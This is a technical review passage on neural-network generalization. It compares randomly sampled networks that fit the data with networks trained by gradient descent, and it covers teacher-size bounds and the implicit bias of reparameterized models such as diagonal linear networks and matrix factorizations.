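Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, trained networks with Adam on 40 points arranged in two spiral arms. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. They scored between 71% and 78% on test points, while the average over all weight settings with the same training loss was between 83% and 87%. This counts against the idea that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, since trained networks should then do especially well on tiny training sets.

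Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks and to networks with up to about a million weights. They combined the Wang-Landau method with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and uses the gradient of the loss to explore more efficiently. Typical low-loss networks generally matched or beat those trained with SGD. On MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of 362 weights, the typical network scored 76% and the SGD network 68%. The advantage weakened as networks got wider and disappeared at a width of 1,000 units.

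These results favor the volume hypothesis, but they could also mean that SGD works badly in very narrow networks. Peleg and Hein found that added width helped SGD but not guess and check, which would explain why the advantage fades. A follow-up from the same group, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, also attributes the problem to training. It studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, and reports an even larger advantage for typical networks. It compares gradient-based training to cooling a material too fast, which traps the network in a poor solution.

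The range of allowed weights may also have helped the sampled networks. Zhang restricted each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width. Within this range, a ReLU network can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, so a sampled network with a very low loss must have a large margin. If Adam's weights grew beyond the range, its networks could have reached the same loss with a smaller margin.

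### From 30 to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the size of the training set could explain why these results differ from those of Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 images and found that SGD did better. Pakman's group trained networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Their base network has one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. They also tested a deeper network with a second convolutional layer and a wider one with 128 hidden units. With 300 or 600 images, each estimate took between 274 and 645 hours on several GPUs.

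For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which applies gradient steps to a real-valued copy of each weight but uses only its sign to compute the output. Adam set the step sizes. Full-batch training used every image at each step, while mini-batches contained 5, 30 or 60 images, depending on the size of the training set. The table gives test accuracies for the base network. The last two columns give the error of random sampling divided by the error of each kind of training.

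| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full batch | Mini-batch | Error ratio, full batch | Error ratio, mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 1.99 | 1.54 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.61 | 1.24 |
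| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.39 | 1.35 |

On MNIST, the advantage of mini-batch training over random sampling fell from 27.4 percentage points with 30 images to 6.7 with 600. The accuracies of random networks also clustered more tightly around their peak as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as data are added.

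### A smaller gap can hide a constant ratio

The error ratios only partly support this conclusion. With full-batch training on MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 points to 13.5, but randomly sampled networks went from making 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones to 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose between 30 and 600 images for the deeper and wider networks. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell for all three.

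A shrinking gap is weak evidence because it is hard to avoid when both errors are falling. Linear regression gives an exact example. Take a model with d weights and n noiseless training examples, where n is less than d and the inputs are standard Gaussian. Let the true weights have squared length d. As in the example with two weights, the training data determine only part of the solution. Gradient descent from zero leaves the rest at zero, while guess and check draws it from a standard Gaussian. The expected squared errors on a new input are

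d − n for gradient descent, and

2(d − n) for guess and check.

With 1,000 weights, going from 100 examples to 900 reduces the gap from 900 to 100. But guess and check still has twice the error of gradient descent until there are 1,000 examples, when both errors are zero.

The right measure depends on the question. On MNIST, where random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, random sampling achieved 38% of full-batch training's improvement over chance with 30 images and 83% with 600. The architecture therefore accounts for a growing share of these networks' ability to generalize at all. But at 600 images, random sampling still produces more than twice as many errors as full-batch training.

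The advantage over random sampling also depends on the training method. At 600 MNIST images, it falls from 13.5 points with full batches to 6.7 with mini-batches, so the small advantage for mini-batches is partly due to worse training. Both versions used Adam rather than plain gradient descent.

The gap between training and random sampling may differ between networks with binary weights and those with continuous weights. According to *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023), typical solutions in simple binary models are completely isolated, so even small changes to the weights cause training errors. Training algorithms usually find dense clusters of solutions instead, and these generalize differently from typical ones. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) reported such clusters in single-layer networks.

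Training-set size also can't fully explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues used 40 to 2,500 training examples, which overlaps with Pakman and colleagues' range. In one study, the typical network beat SGD by 8 points with 250 MNIST images, while in the other, the base network lost to training by 12 to 17 points with 300 images. The networks had 362 and 75,958 weights, respectively, and also differed in the kind of weights allowed and in how they were trained.

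The studies also disagree on what width does to randomly sampled networks. Pakman and colleagues found the wider network slightly better than the base network in five of six comparisons. Width made almost no difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and it made typical networks worse on Zhang's spirals.

### Linear classifiers

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied the effect of more data on linear classifiers trained on examples from two overlapping classes. They proved that when the number of examples per weight is small enough, all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the data have nearly the same test error. In simulations with 3,000 weights and between 30 and 3,000 examples, they compared this typical error with that of the classifier found by gradient descent. Gradient descent did clearly better at every size, so classifiers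 as good as the trained one are extremely rare among those that fit the data. Its advantage vanishes as the number of examples per weight increases further, because fewer classifiers fit the data.

In *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020) had reached a more favorable conclusion about random sampling. They trained linear classifiers on 350 images of the digits 0 and 1. Nearly all the classifiers that fit these images scored at least 95% on test images, though some of them got almost every test image wrong. Chen and El Alaoui point out that the study's theory implicitly assumes that the classes move further apart as the number of dimensions grows. They agree that typical classifiers do well when the classes are far apart. An easy task can therefore make random sampling look good even with little data.

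### The volume around one solution

Fitting more data also changes which solutions occupy the most volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each one. A fully connected network trained on all 60,000 images also had low loss on a subset of 60, but its low-loss region for that subset was much smaller than that of a network trained on only those 60 images. The network with the smaller region had a test accuracy of about 98%, compared with about 67% for the other.

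As Fan and colleagues added training images, nearly all the low-loss regions shrank. Networks trained on less data soon failed on the new images, and their regions disappeared. The better solutions then had the largest regions left, although those regions hadn't grown. In the fully connected MNIST networks, the longest distance from a trained solution to the edge of its region fell roughly as D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images. Going from 60 images to 60,000 therefore shortens that distance by a factor of about 3.5, which reduces the region's volume by a factor of about 3.5^n in a network with n weights.

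The pattern sometimes failed on a spiral dataset and on modular arithmetic, where training with enough data found solutions with smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, because many small regions can have a large total volume.

For instance, suppose that one bad region has a probability of 10^(−1000) under the prior and that each good region has a probability of 10^(−1010). The bad region is ten billion times larger than any single good one. But if there are 10^20 good regions, their total probability is 10^(−990), and a random draw that lands in one of these regions is almost certain to land in a good one. Reordering the 64 hidden units of a layer gives up to about 10^89 copies of the same function, but good and bad functions usually have equally many copies, so these cancel in the comparison. Other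 differences in the number of regions don't cancel, and measurements around a single network can't detect them.

Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, write the distinction between volume and optimizer as a sum. Let A and B be two sets of weights with low training loss, such as all the good solutions and all the bad ones. Then

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [r(A)/r(B)]

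Let P be the probability that training ends in a given set of solutions, and V the probability that randomly drawn starting weights already lie in that set. The ratio r = P/V is then the factor by which training raises or lowers the probability of the set. V reflects the architecture and its weight distribution, and r reflects the optimizer. The Wang-Landau method estimates V for whole sets of solutions.

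Scherlis and Belrose instead measured the neighborhood of one trained network at a time, meaning the nearby weights that give almost the same outputs. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that a random draw from the starting distribution had about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in this neighborhood. That estimate is probably too low, because a limited sample of random directions tends to miss the few in which the neighborhood extends very far, and those contribute most to the total. The probability of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia from anywhere in weight space is at least as large as the true probability of landing in the neighborhood, and could be far larger.

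They also repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison of an ordinary network with a deliberately bad one, using CIFAR-10. The bad network had the larger neighborhood for much of training, until it began to overfit. By the end, it had the smaller one, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

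## What can be proved about randomly drawn networks that fit the data?

Experiments with random networks work only for small training sets or special kinds of network, but theorems can cover training sets of any size because they bound the share of the posterior that generalizes poorly without sampling from it. Most show that random draws generalize if a small network can compute the target function. But in one setting, random draws provably do no better than chance.

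### A bound from the target's prior probability

Suppose that a target function produces all the labels without error, and that random weights compute this function with probability p. Call a function bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. A bad function fits n independent training examples with probability at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

So, averaged over training sets, the bad functions that fit have a total prior probability of at most e^(−εn). The target always fits, so the total prior probability of all the fitting functions is at least p. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

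P(a posterior draw is bad) ≤ e^(−εn) / p

This probability is at most δ if the number of examples is at least

n = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, a target with p = 2^(−20) needs about 370 examples and one with p = 2^(−200) needs about 2,900. The second target is about 10^54 times less likely but needs only about eight times as many examples. The formula doesn't include the number of weights.

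Buzaglo and colleagues proved a very similar bound by analyzing guess and check. This procedure draws the target after about 1/p tries on average, so it effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p functions that doesn't depend on the training data. By classical learning theory, choosing from a list of that length requires about ln(1/p)/ε examples. Pakman and colleagues describe the prior as supplying an effective finite class of functions in this way.

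The bound also implies a conditional version of the volume hypothesis. If p = 2^(−20) and there are 1,000 examples, bad functions make up on average less than 10^(−15) of the posterior.

Applying this to gradient descent requires another assumption. If training is at most R times as likely as the posterior to produce a function from any given set, the chance of ending at a bad function is at most R·e^(−εn)/p. With R = 1,000, the same guarantee requires about 140 more examples. Gradient descent can therefore differ a good deal from random sampling and still generalize, unless it strongly favors the rare bad functions.

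### How a small network makes its function likely

None of this helps if p is extremely small, and the proof so far uses no property of neural networks. Buzaglo and colleagues use programs written in bits to illustrate how an architecture can make p large. Every program ends with an END marker, and the computer ignores anything after it. If one picks 1,000 bits at random, the probability of getting a particular 20-bit program is at least 2^(−20), because the other 980 bits can be anything. The probability is the same if one picks a million bits. But if one picks uniformly among complete programs with nothing after the marker, a short program is no more likely than a long one.

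A wide network can have unused parts too. Let the teacher be a small network that computes the target, and the student a larger network of the same depth with random weights. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and give zero weight to inputs from the other units. The weights going into those other units can then take any of the Q values. If copying the teacher fixes c of the student's weights, then p is at least Q^(−c).

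Some architectures also multiply each unit's input by an adjustable scale. If the activation function maps zero to zero, setting a unit's scale and bias to zero makes the unit output zero. All the other weights into and out of that unit can then take any value, so a network can copy the teacher with far fewer parameters fixed.

The table shows this calculation for a student with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output. The teacher's hidden layers have 20 units, and each weight has four possible values. The last column gives the number of examples that guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

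| Basis of the guarantee | Weights or scales fixed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every weight in the student | 1,013,001 | 28 million |
| Copying the teacher, plain network | 21,241 | 590,000 |
| Copying the teacher, network with scales | 4,622 | 130,000 |
| Training only networks of the teacher's size | 661 | 18,000 |

Random sampling thus has a much better guarantee than the student's size suggests, though a weaker one than if the teacher's size were known in advance. Extra width still weakens the guarantee. Each added unit requires fixing one more weight for every teacher unit in the next layer of the plain network, but only two numbers in the network with scales.

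Nobody knows whether real tasks have teachers this small. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has a test error of about 30% on the ImageNet photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would account for this error if a network with one eighth as many channels in each layer, about 241,000 weights in all, labelled every image correctly. They could not check whether such a network exists, because training may fail to find it even if it does.

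Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, gave a shorter proof and extended the result to teachers that make mistakes. They replaced the requirement of a perfect fit with a Gibbs posterior, which favors networks with low training error but doesn't exclude the rest. The error of a network drawn from this posterior is at most the teacher's error plus a penalty for the teacher's size.

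This suggests measuring the complexity of a dataset by C(ε), the size of the smallest network with error ε. In slides on the work, Dziugaite and Roy show that if C(ε) grows as ε^(−q), the error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(q+1)). With q = 3, halving the error takes at most about 16 times as much data. If the error falls more slowly in practice, that would be evidence that fitting the data requires larger teacher networks than assumed.

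### Fitting wrong labels

A network that fits mislabelled examples can't compute the target exactly. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each of the teacher's labels is flipped with probability η, the error of a posterior draw on new, equally noisy labels approaches 2η(1 − η). With 10% of labels flipped, that is 18%, while the best possible predictor has an error of 10%. Measured against the teacher's original labels, the random network's error on new inputs is η, the same as the rate of noise in its training data. Researchers call this tempered overfitting because the error is neither optimal nor close to chance.

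The basic bound explains part of this result. A function with error e on the noisy labels fits n examples with probability (1 − e)^n. To fit them, a copy of the teacher also has to memorize which labels are wrong. That takes about n·H(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log2 η − (1 − η) log2(1 − η)

If a network can store these bits efficiently, random weights fit the data with probability of at least roughly 2^(−n·H(η)). Functions with error e or more then have a posterior probability of at most about

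[(1 − e) · 2^(H(η))]^n

which shrinks to zero if e is greater than 1 − 2^(−H(η)), or about 28% when η = 0.1. Harel and colleagues proved this weaker limit even for flips that depend on the input. The 18% figure requires flips that are independent of it.

The hardest part of Harel and colleagues' proof was constructing a network that memorizes the flipped labels with close to the minimum number of weights. Their theorem covers networks with binary inputs, two-valued weights and units that output only 0 or 1. For n training examples, it requires at least 16 layers and layers wider than about n^(3/4) units, or about 32,000 for a million examples. The total number of units must stay well below n, though the number of weights can be far larger than n. They also proved that choosing the smallest network that fits the data gives the same limiting error as drawing one at random from all the networks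 that fit.

### Continuous weights

Counting exact copies doesn't work for continuous weights, because a random real number has zero probability of exactly equaling any given value. Buzaglo and colleagues handled the case of networks with one hidden layer by assuming that the training examples are at least some minimum angle from the teacher's decision boundaries, so that small changes to the copied weights don't change how the network labels the training examples.

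Madhow and Wang extended the argument to ReLU networks of any depth. They consider a student of width W and depth D with weights spread uniformly between −M and M, and a teacher of width w and depth d that is always within τ/2 of the target. In each layer, w units approximately copy the teacher. The rest get strongly negative biases and almost no input from those w units, so their ReLUs output zero and their outgoing weights can be anything. The construction restricts about wWD weights to short intervals instead of fixing them exactly, so the set of approximate copies has positive volume.

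For a student that fits every training example to within τ, the chance of missing the target by more than τ on a new input is then of order

wdWD / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. The extra d appears because small errors in the copied weights can grow exponentially with depth, so the intervals have to be much shorter for a deep teacher. A student of this size has about W²D weights, so the result improves on counting them all when W is much larger than wd.

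If an adversary changes m of the training targets by a limited amount, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. Madhow and Wang prove this by adding a small network to the teacher that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example, although random solutions don't have to work this way. They also assume a larger weight range M, some extra width and inputs that don't cluster too tightly. If a fixed fraction of the targets is corrupted, the bound on the error is at least about W times that fraction. With a width of 1,000 and 1% corruption, the bound exceeds one, so it gives no information.

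With noiseless real-valued targets, random draws can even reach zero generalization error. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) proved this in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. They divided the weights that fit the training data into correct solutions, which compute the target exactly, and incorrect ones, and compared the dimensions of the two sets. Each training example removes at least one dimension from the incorrect set. The correct set keeps its dimension because its weights fit every example. Once the incorrect set has the lower dimension, a random solution is correct with probability one. This happens after at most D_all − D_correct + 1 examples, where D_all is the number of weights in the network and D_correct is the dimension of the correct set.

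In the example with two weights, only one point on the plane computes the target, so the bound is three examples, although two are enough. For the plain network in the table, with a smooth activation such as tanh and continuous weights, the bound is 21,242 examples. This is far below the 590,000 needed for 5% error in the table, because an exact real-valued target carries much more information than a yes-or-no label.

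Yoshida and colleagues also proved that for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, the bound depends only on the number of weights in the teacher. This is weaker evidence for the architecture position than it seems, because m + 1 examples in general position determine a linear function of m inputs with a constant term, and the teacher always has at least m + 1 weights. With as many examples as the teacher has weights, every solution is therefore correct, regardless of how it is found.

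### Width can remove the bias and depth can create it

Alexander and colleagues studied a problem with too few examples for that. The task is to recover a matrix W* from measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries with known weights. There are fewer measurements than entries, but W* has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The estimate is a product of d weight matrices, W_d···W_1, with k hidden units between consecutive matrices. An activation function may follow each matrix except the last.

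As the width k grows, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than drawing random weights without looking at the data. To see why, take a product of two random matrices without an activation function. Each entry is

W_ij = Σ_l (W_2)_il · (W_1)_lj

where l runs over the k hidden units. A sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian. Two entries in the same row share the factors from W_2, but their factors from W_1 are independent with mean zero, so the entries are uncorrelated. In the limit they are jointly Gaussian and therefore independent. Measuring some combinations of the entries then gives no information about perpendicular ones, just as fitting w1 + 2·w2 = 5 with a Gaussian prior gives no information about 2·w1 − w2.

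Alexander and colleagues proved this for activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. With Gaussian weights, guess and check's advantage over ignoring the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. By contrast, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from a small random start recovers W* in the two-layer linear case if the measurements meet a certain condition, because its path is biased toward low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues say theirs is the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

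Depth has the opposite effect, because multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. As layers are added, the product approaches rank one, and its rows become nearly multiples of a single vector. For square Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the second-largest stretch to the largest shrinks by an average of about 13% per layer at width 5, but only 0.5% at width 100. A wide network therefore needs to be much deeper to develop the same preference for low rank.

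If W* has rank one and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, almost any near-rank-one matrix that fits the measurements is close to W*. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a bad draw falls at least as fast as 1/d. Their theorem covers linear networks whose random weights are rescaled so that their product has the same norm as W*. The preference for rank one helps here because W* has rank one, but it should hurt when the target has a higher rank. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, greater depth made guess and check perform worse.

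Buzaglo and colleagues saw a similar effect of depth in a linear model where each coefficient is a product of several weights. The true model had one non-zero coefficient. Random solutions weren't much better with two or three weights per coefficient than with one, but they were significantly better with many more.

The result on width is compatible with the teacher bounds because those bounds require more examples as the student gets wider. Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed, so a wide enough student always has fewer than the bounds require. Their width experiments used 15 measurements of a 5 × 5 matrix W*. Guess and check would succeed at any width with 25 independent measurements, because only W* would fit them exactly. With 15, guess and check needs a prior that favors low rank, which a very wide product of two matrices doesn't provide.

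The result also does not mean that every wide random network generalizes at chance. Each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single non-zero entry, and these inputs are perpendicular to each other. Photographs have much more in common, so a wide random network's outputs for different photographs are correlated, and fitting some of them gives information about others. Width made little difference to guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The theorem also holds the acceptable training loss constant as the width grows, so it does not settle whether a stricter threshold for wider networks would help.

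### Solutions that random sampling almost never finds

Even when random solutions generalize, training may find very different ones. The clearest evidence comes from the binary perceptron, which has N weights, each −1 or 1, and outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Physicists have studied how many weight settings fit a set of random examples and how far apart these settings are.

A rough calculation for N = 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples shows why typical solutions are isolated. An example's margin is its weighted sum divided by √N, with a positive sign if the example is classified correctly. In a typical solution, the margins are spread roughly like the positive half of a standard Gaussian. Flipping one weight moves each margin up or down by 0.02. About 80 examples have margins below 0.02, and roughly half of them move down and become errors. If these errors are independent,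 the chance that a given flip causes none is about e^(−40), so it is very unlikely that any of the 10,000 possible flips gives another solution.

A search that changes a few weights at a time should therefore struggle, but simple algorithms often succeed. Baldassi and colleagues attributed this success to dense clusters of solutions, which they found in *Subdominant Dense Clusters* by giving more weight to solutions with many others nearby. The clusters contain only a tiny fraction of all solutions, but those solutions generalized better than typical ones. Large margins may be part of the reason, since by the rough calculation, a solution whose values are all above 0.02 remains a solution after any single weight is flipped.

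Mathematicians have since proved parts of this picture. In 2021, Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, showed that nearly all solutions are isolated in a symmetric version of the perceptron, where the size of each weighted sum must stay below a threshold. Abbe, Li and Sly then proved that when there are few enough examples per weight, both this version and the standard one also have a rare connected cluster of solutions that extends across almost the whole space. An efficient algorithm finds solutions in that cluster with high probability.

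In these models, the posterior and the algorithm put nearly all their probability on different functions, so the factor R is enormous and a guarantee for random draws doesn't automatically carry over to the algorithm. The perceptron avoids this problem if there is enough data, because it has only 2^N weight settings. The chance that any setting with error above ε fits all n examples is at most 2^N · e^(−εn), which is the basic bound with p = 2^(−N). With 10,000 weights and about 139,000 examples, all the solutions very probably have an error below 5%, including the rare ones. With fewer examples, it can matter which solution the algorithm finds. In a large network that contains many copies of a small teacher, p is much larger than 1/(number of functions), so random draws may become reliable with far fewer examples than are needed to make every solution reliable.

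## How does parameterization change what gradient descent finds?

In the example with two weights, gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. This result depends on training w1 and w2 directly. If we express w1 and w2 in terms of other parameters and train those instead, gradient descent can end at a different point on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, even though the set of linear functions, the data, the loss and the update rule stay the same.

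### Writing each weight as a difference of squares

We can write w_i as u_i² − v_i² and train u1, u2, v1 and v2. Each w_i can still take any real value, so the model expresses the same functions as before. Researchers call this model a diagonal linear network because it is equivalent to a two-layer network in which each input has its own path to the output.

Let r = 5 − w1 − 2·w2 be the current error and r²/2 the loss. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, which follows differential equations. For the training input (x1, x2) = (1, 2), the chain rule gives

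du_i/dt = 2·r·x_i·u_i and dv_i/dt = −2·r·x_i·v_i

Each variable changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If all four start at a small number α, then

w_i = α²·(e^(4·x_i·s) − e^(−4·x_i·s))

where s is the error r added up over the training time so far. The second exponential soon becomes negligible. That leaves w1 ≈ α²·e^(4s) and w2 ≈ α²·e^(8s), so w1 ≈ α·√w2. With α = 0.01, training ends at about (0.016, 2.492), and the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5) as α shrinks to zero.

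With plain weights, w2 moves twice as fast as w1 because its input is twice as large, so gradient descent reaches (1, 2). With this parameterization, w2 has twice the exponential growth rate, so it fits the example almost alone while w1 is still tiny. The parameters can't start at exactly zero, because all four derivatives would be zero and the parameters would never change.

The point (0, 2.5) has a larger squared length than (1, 2) (6.25 compared with 5) but a smaller sum of absolute values (2.5 compared with 3). No solution has a smaller sum. The gradient-free search that changed one weight at a time ended at the same point. For the input (2, −1), this solution predicts −2.5, while (1, 2) predicts 0. Which prediction is better depends on the target. A preference for a small sum of absolute values tends to give sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero, and these generalize well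 if only a few inputs matter.

### A metric that depends on position

The same calculation works for other parameterizations. Suppose the weights of the linear function are w = G(θ), where θ contains the trainable numbers. Gradient flow on θ then moves w according to

dw/dt = −J·Jᵀ·∇L(w)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to θ. With plain weights, J·Jᵀ is the identity matrix. In general it speeds up movement in some directions and slows it in others, by amounts that depend on the current position. In geometric terms, the function follows the gradient under a different measure of distance, or metric.

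In the difference-of-squares model, the product u_i·v_i stays at α² throughout training, and the equation becomes

dw_i/dt = −4·√(w_i² + 4α⁴)·∂L/∂w_i

A weight close to zero barely moves, while a large weight moves at a speed roughly proportional to its size.

Sometimes a single convex function R(w), called a potential, captures the whole effect of the metric:

d/dt ∇R(w) = −∇L(w)

This equation is the small-step limit of mirror descent, an older algorithm that applies gradient steps to ∇R(w) instead of w. For a linear model, ∇L is always a combination of the training inputs, so ∇R remains one too if it starts at zero. At an interpolating solution, that is the textbook condition for minimizing R among all solutions that fit the data. With plain weights, R is half the squared Euclidean norm, which gives the minimum-norm result from before. For differences of squares, it is

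R(w) = ¼ · Σ_i [ w_i·arcsinh(w_i/(2α²)) − √(w_i² + 4α⁴) ]

When α is very small, R is close to ½·ln(1/α) times the sum of the absolute values, so the result from the two-weight example holds for any number of weights and examples. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that training in this model converges to the minimizer of R, whereas earlier work had assumed convergence.

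This result is exact for full-batch gradient flow. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) modelled SGD with a finite step size and found that its noise has the same effect as a smaller α. In simulations with 40 examples and 100 true weights, five of them non-zero, SGD recovered the weights more accurately than full-batch gradient descent did.

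### When a potential exists

Li and colleagues also gave a general condition under which gradient flow has a potential. Let ∇G_i be the direction in θ that raises w_i fastest. The parameterization commutes if following ∇G_i for some time and then ∇G_j leads to the same θ as following them in the opposite order. In terms of derivatives,

∇²G_j·∇G_i − ∇²G_i·∇G_j = 0 for every pair i, j

The difference-of-squares parameterization commutes because each w_i has its own u_i and v_i. If a parameterization commutes and some regularity conditions hold, gradient flow is a mirror flow whose potential depends only on the parameterization and the starting point.

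Matrix factorization fails the condition. For example, if the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are the products of two numbers a and b, its top row is (a², ab). The direction that raises a² increases the size of a and leaves b unchanged, while the direction that raises ab is (b, a). From (a, b) = (1, 0), doubling a and then following the second direction for 0.88 units of time leads to about (2.83, 2), but the opposite order leads to about (2.83, 1). The result therefore depends on the order in which training changes the entries as well as on the total change.

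Li and colleagues proved that matrix factorization also fails a slightly weaker condition that every parameterization with a potential must meet. So no potential can describe its gradient flow from every starting point and for every loss, including losses that change during training.

They also proved that, conversely, any mirror flow with a smooth potential has a parameterization in which ordinary gradient flow produces the same path. So within this family of algorithms, replacing the optimizer is equivalent to keeping gradient descent and changing the parameterization.

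### Products of matrices and low rank

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied recovering a matrix from too few measurements. In one experiment, they had 300 measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two. Gradient descent on the matrix entries, starting from zero, gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, which generally doesn't have low rank. When they instead wrote the matrix as U·Uᵀ, with U also 50 × 50 so that the factorization placed no limit on the rank, gradient descent from small initial values recovered the true matrix well.

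They conjectured that the method finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). A matrix with few non-zero singular values has low rank, so minimizing the nuclear norm tends to give low-rank matrices, just as minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to give sparse weights. They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute. Such matrices share a set of principal directions, and in those directions the problem reduces to training the squares of separate numbers, much as in the two-weight example.

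Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the analysis to products of N matrices. If consecutive factors start out balanced in size, which is nearly true for small random starts, each singular value σ of the product follows

dσ/dt = −N·σ^(2 − 2/N)·g

where g is the slope of the loss in that singular value's direction. With N = 1 there is no factorization, and the size of σ doesn't matter. With the same g, a singular value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than one of 1 when N = 2, and about 460 times more slowly when N = 3.

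Suppose each weight in the two-weight example is a product of equal positive factors and starts at 0.0001. With two factors per weight, w1 ends at about 0.016. With three, w1 grows only sevenfold, to about 0.0007, by the time w2 has grown enough to fit the example.

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth by reconstructing 100 × 100 matrices of rank five or ten from some of their entries. Given enough entries, factorizations of every depth found the true matrix, which also had the smallest nuclear norm. With fewer entries, the factorizations recovered the matrix more accurately than nuclear-norm minimization did. Their solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank, and this tendency was stronger at depth three than at depth two. These results count against the nuclear-norm conjecture when data are scarce,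 which is when the implicit bias matters most.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the process as greedy. Training first fits the data as well as it can with a matrix of rank one, and raises the rank by one each time it gets stuck. The simplest case is one in which every entry of the target is known. If the target has eigenvalues μ_i and training starts from α times the identity matrix, the learned eigenvalues are

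σ_i(t) = α·μ_i / (α + (μ_i − α)·e^(−2·μ_i·t))

Each eigenvalue stays near zero until about t = ln(1/α)/(2μ_i), then rises quickly. With α = 10^(−6), μ_1 = 4 and μ_2 = 1, the first rises at about t = 1.7 and the second at about t = 6.9. At t = 4 the learned matrix has eigenvalues of about 4 and 0.003, so it is nearly rank one. Under some further assumptions, they showed that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization behaves this way for general losses, and used this to construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

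### A case where every norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out other norms as well. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix in which both off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, x, is missing.

The nuclear norm and the Frobenius norm are smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. Every solution has rank two, but the distance to rank one shrinks to zero as x grows. At x = 10, for example, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. A preference for small norms therefore keeps x bounded, while a preference for low rank pushes it towards infinity.

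The determinant decides what gradient flow does. Every solution has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, but with balanced starting weights, the determinant of the learned matrix W never changes sign during training. Under common random starting distributions, it is positive with probability one half, and then

x·W_22 > W_12·W_21

at all times. As training fits the data, the right side approaches 1 and W_22 approaches 0, so x has to grow without limit. By the time W_22 has fallen to 0.01, x is about 100. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while the matrix approaches rank one.

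This holds for any depth of two or more, however small the starting weights are. If the bottom-right entry is a small non-zero number instead of 0, x stays finite but can still end up far from the value that minimizes a given norm. Razin and Cohen concluded that gradient descent here is better described as minimizing rank than as minimizing any norm. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) instead describes the bias as a growth process that amplifies some directions and suppresses others, which fits the equation for the singular values more directly.

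### Convolutions and sparsity in frequency

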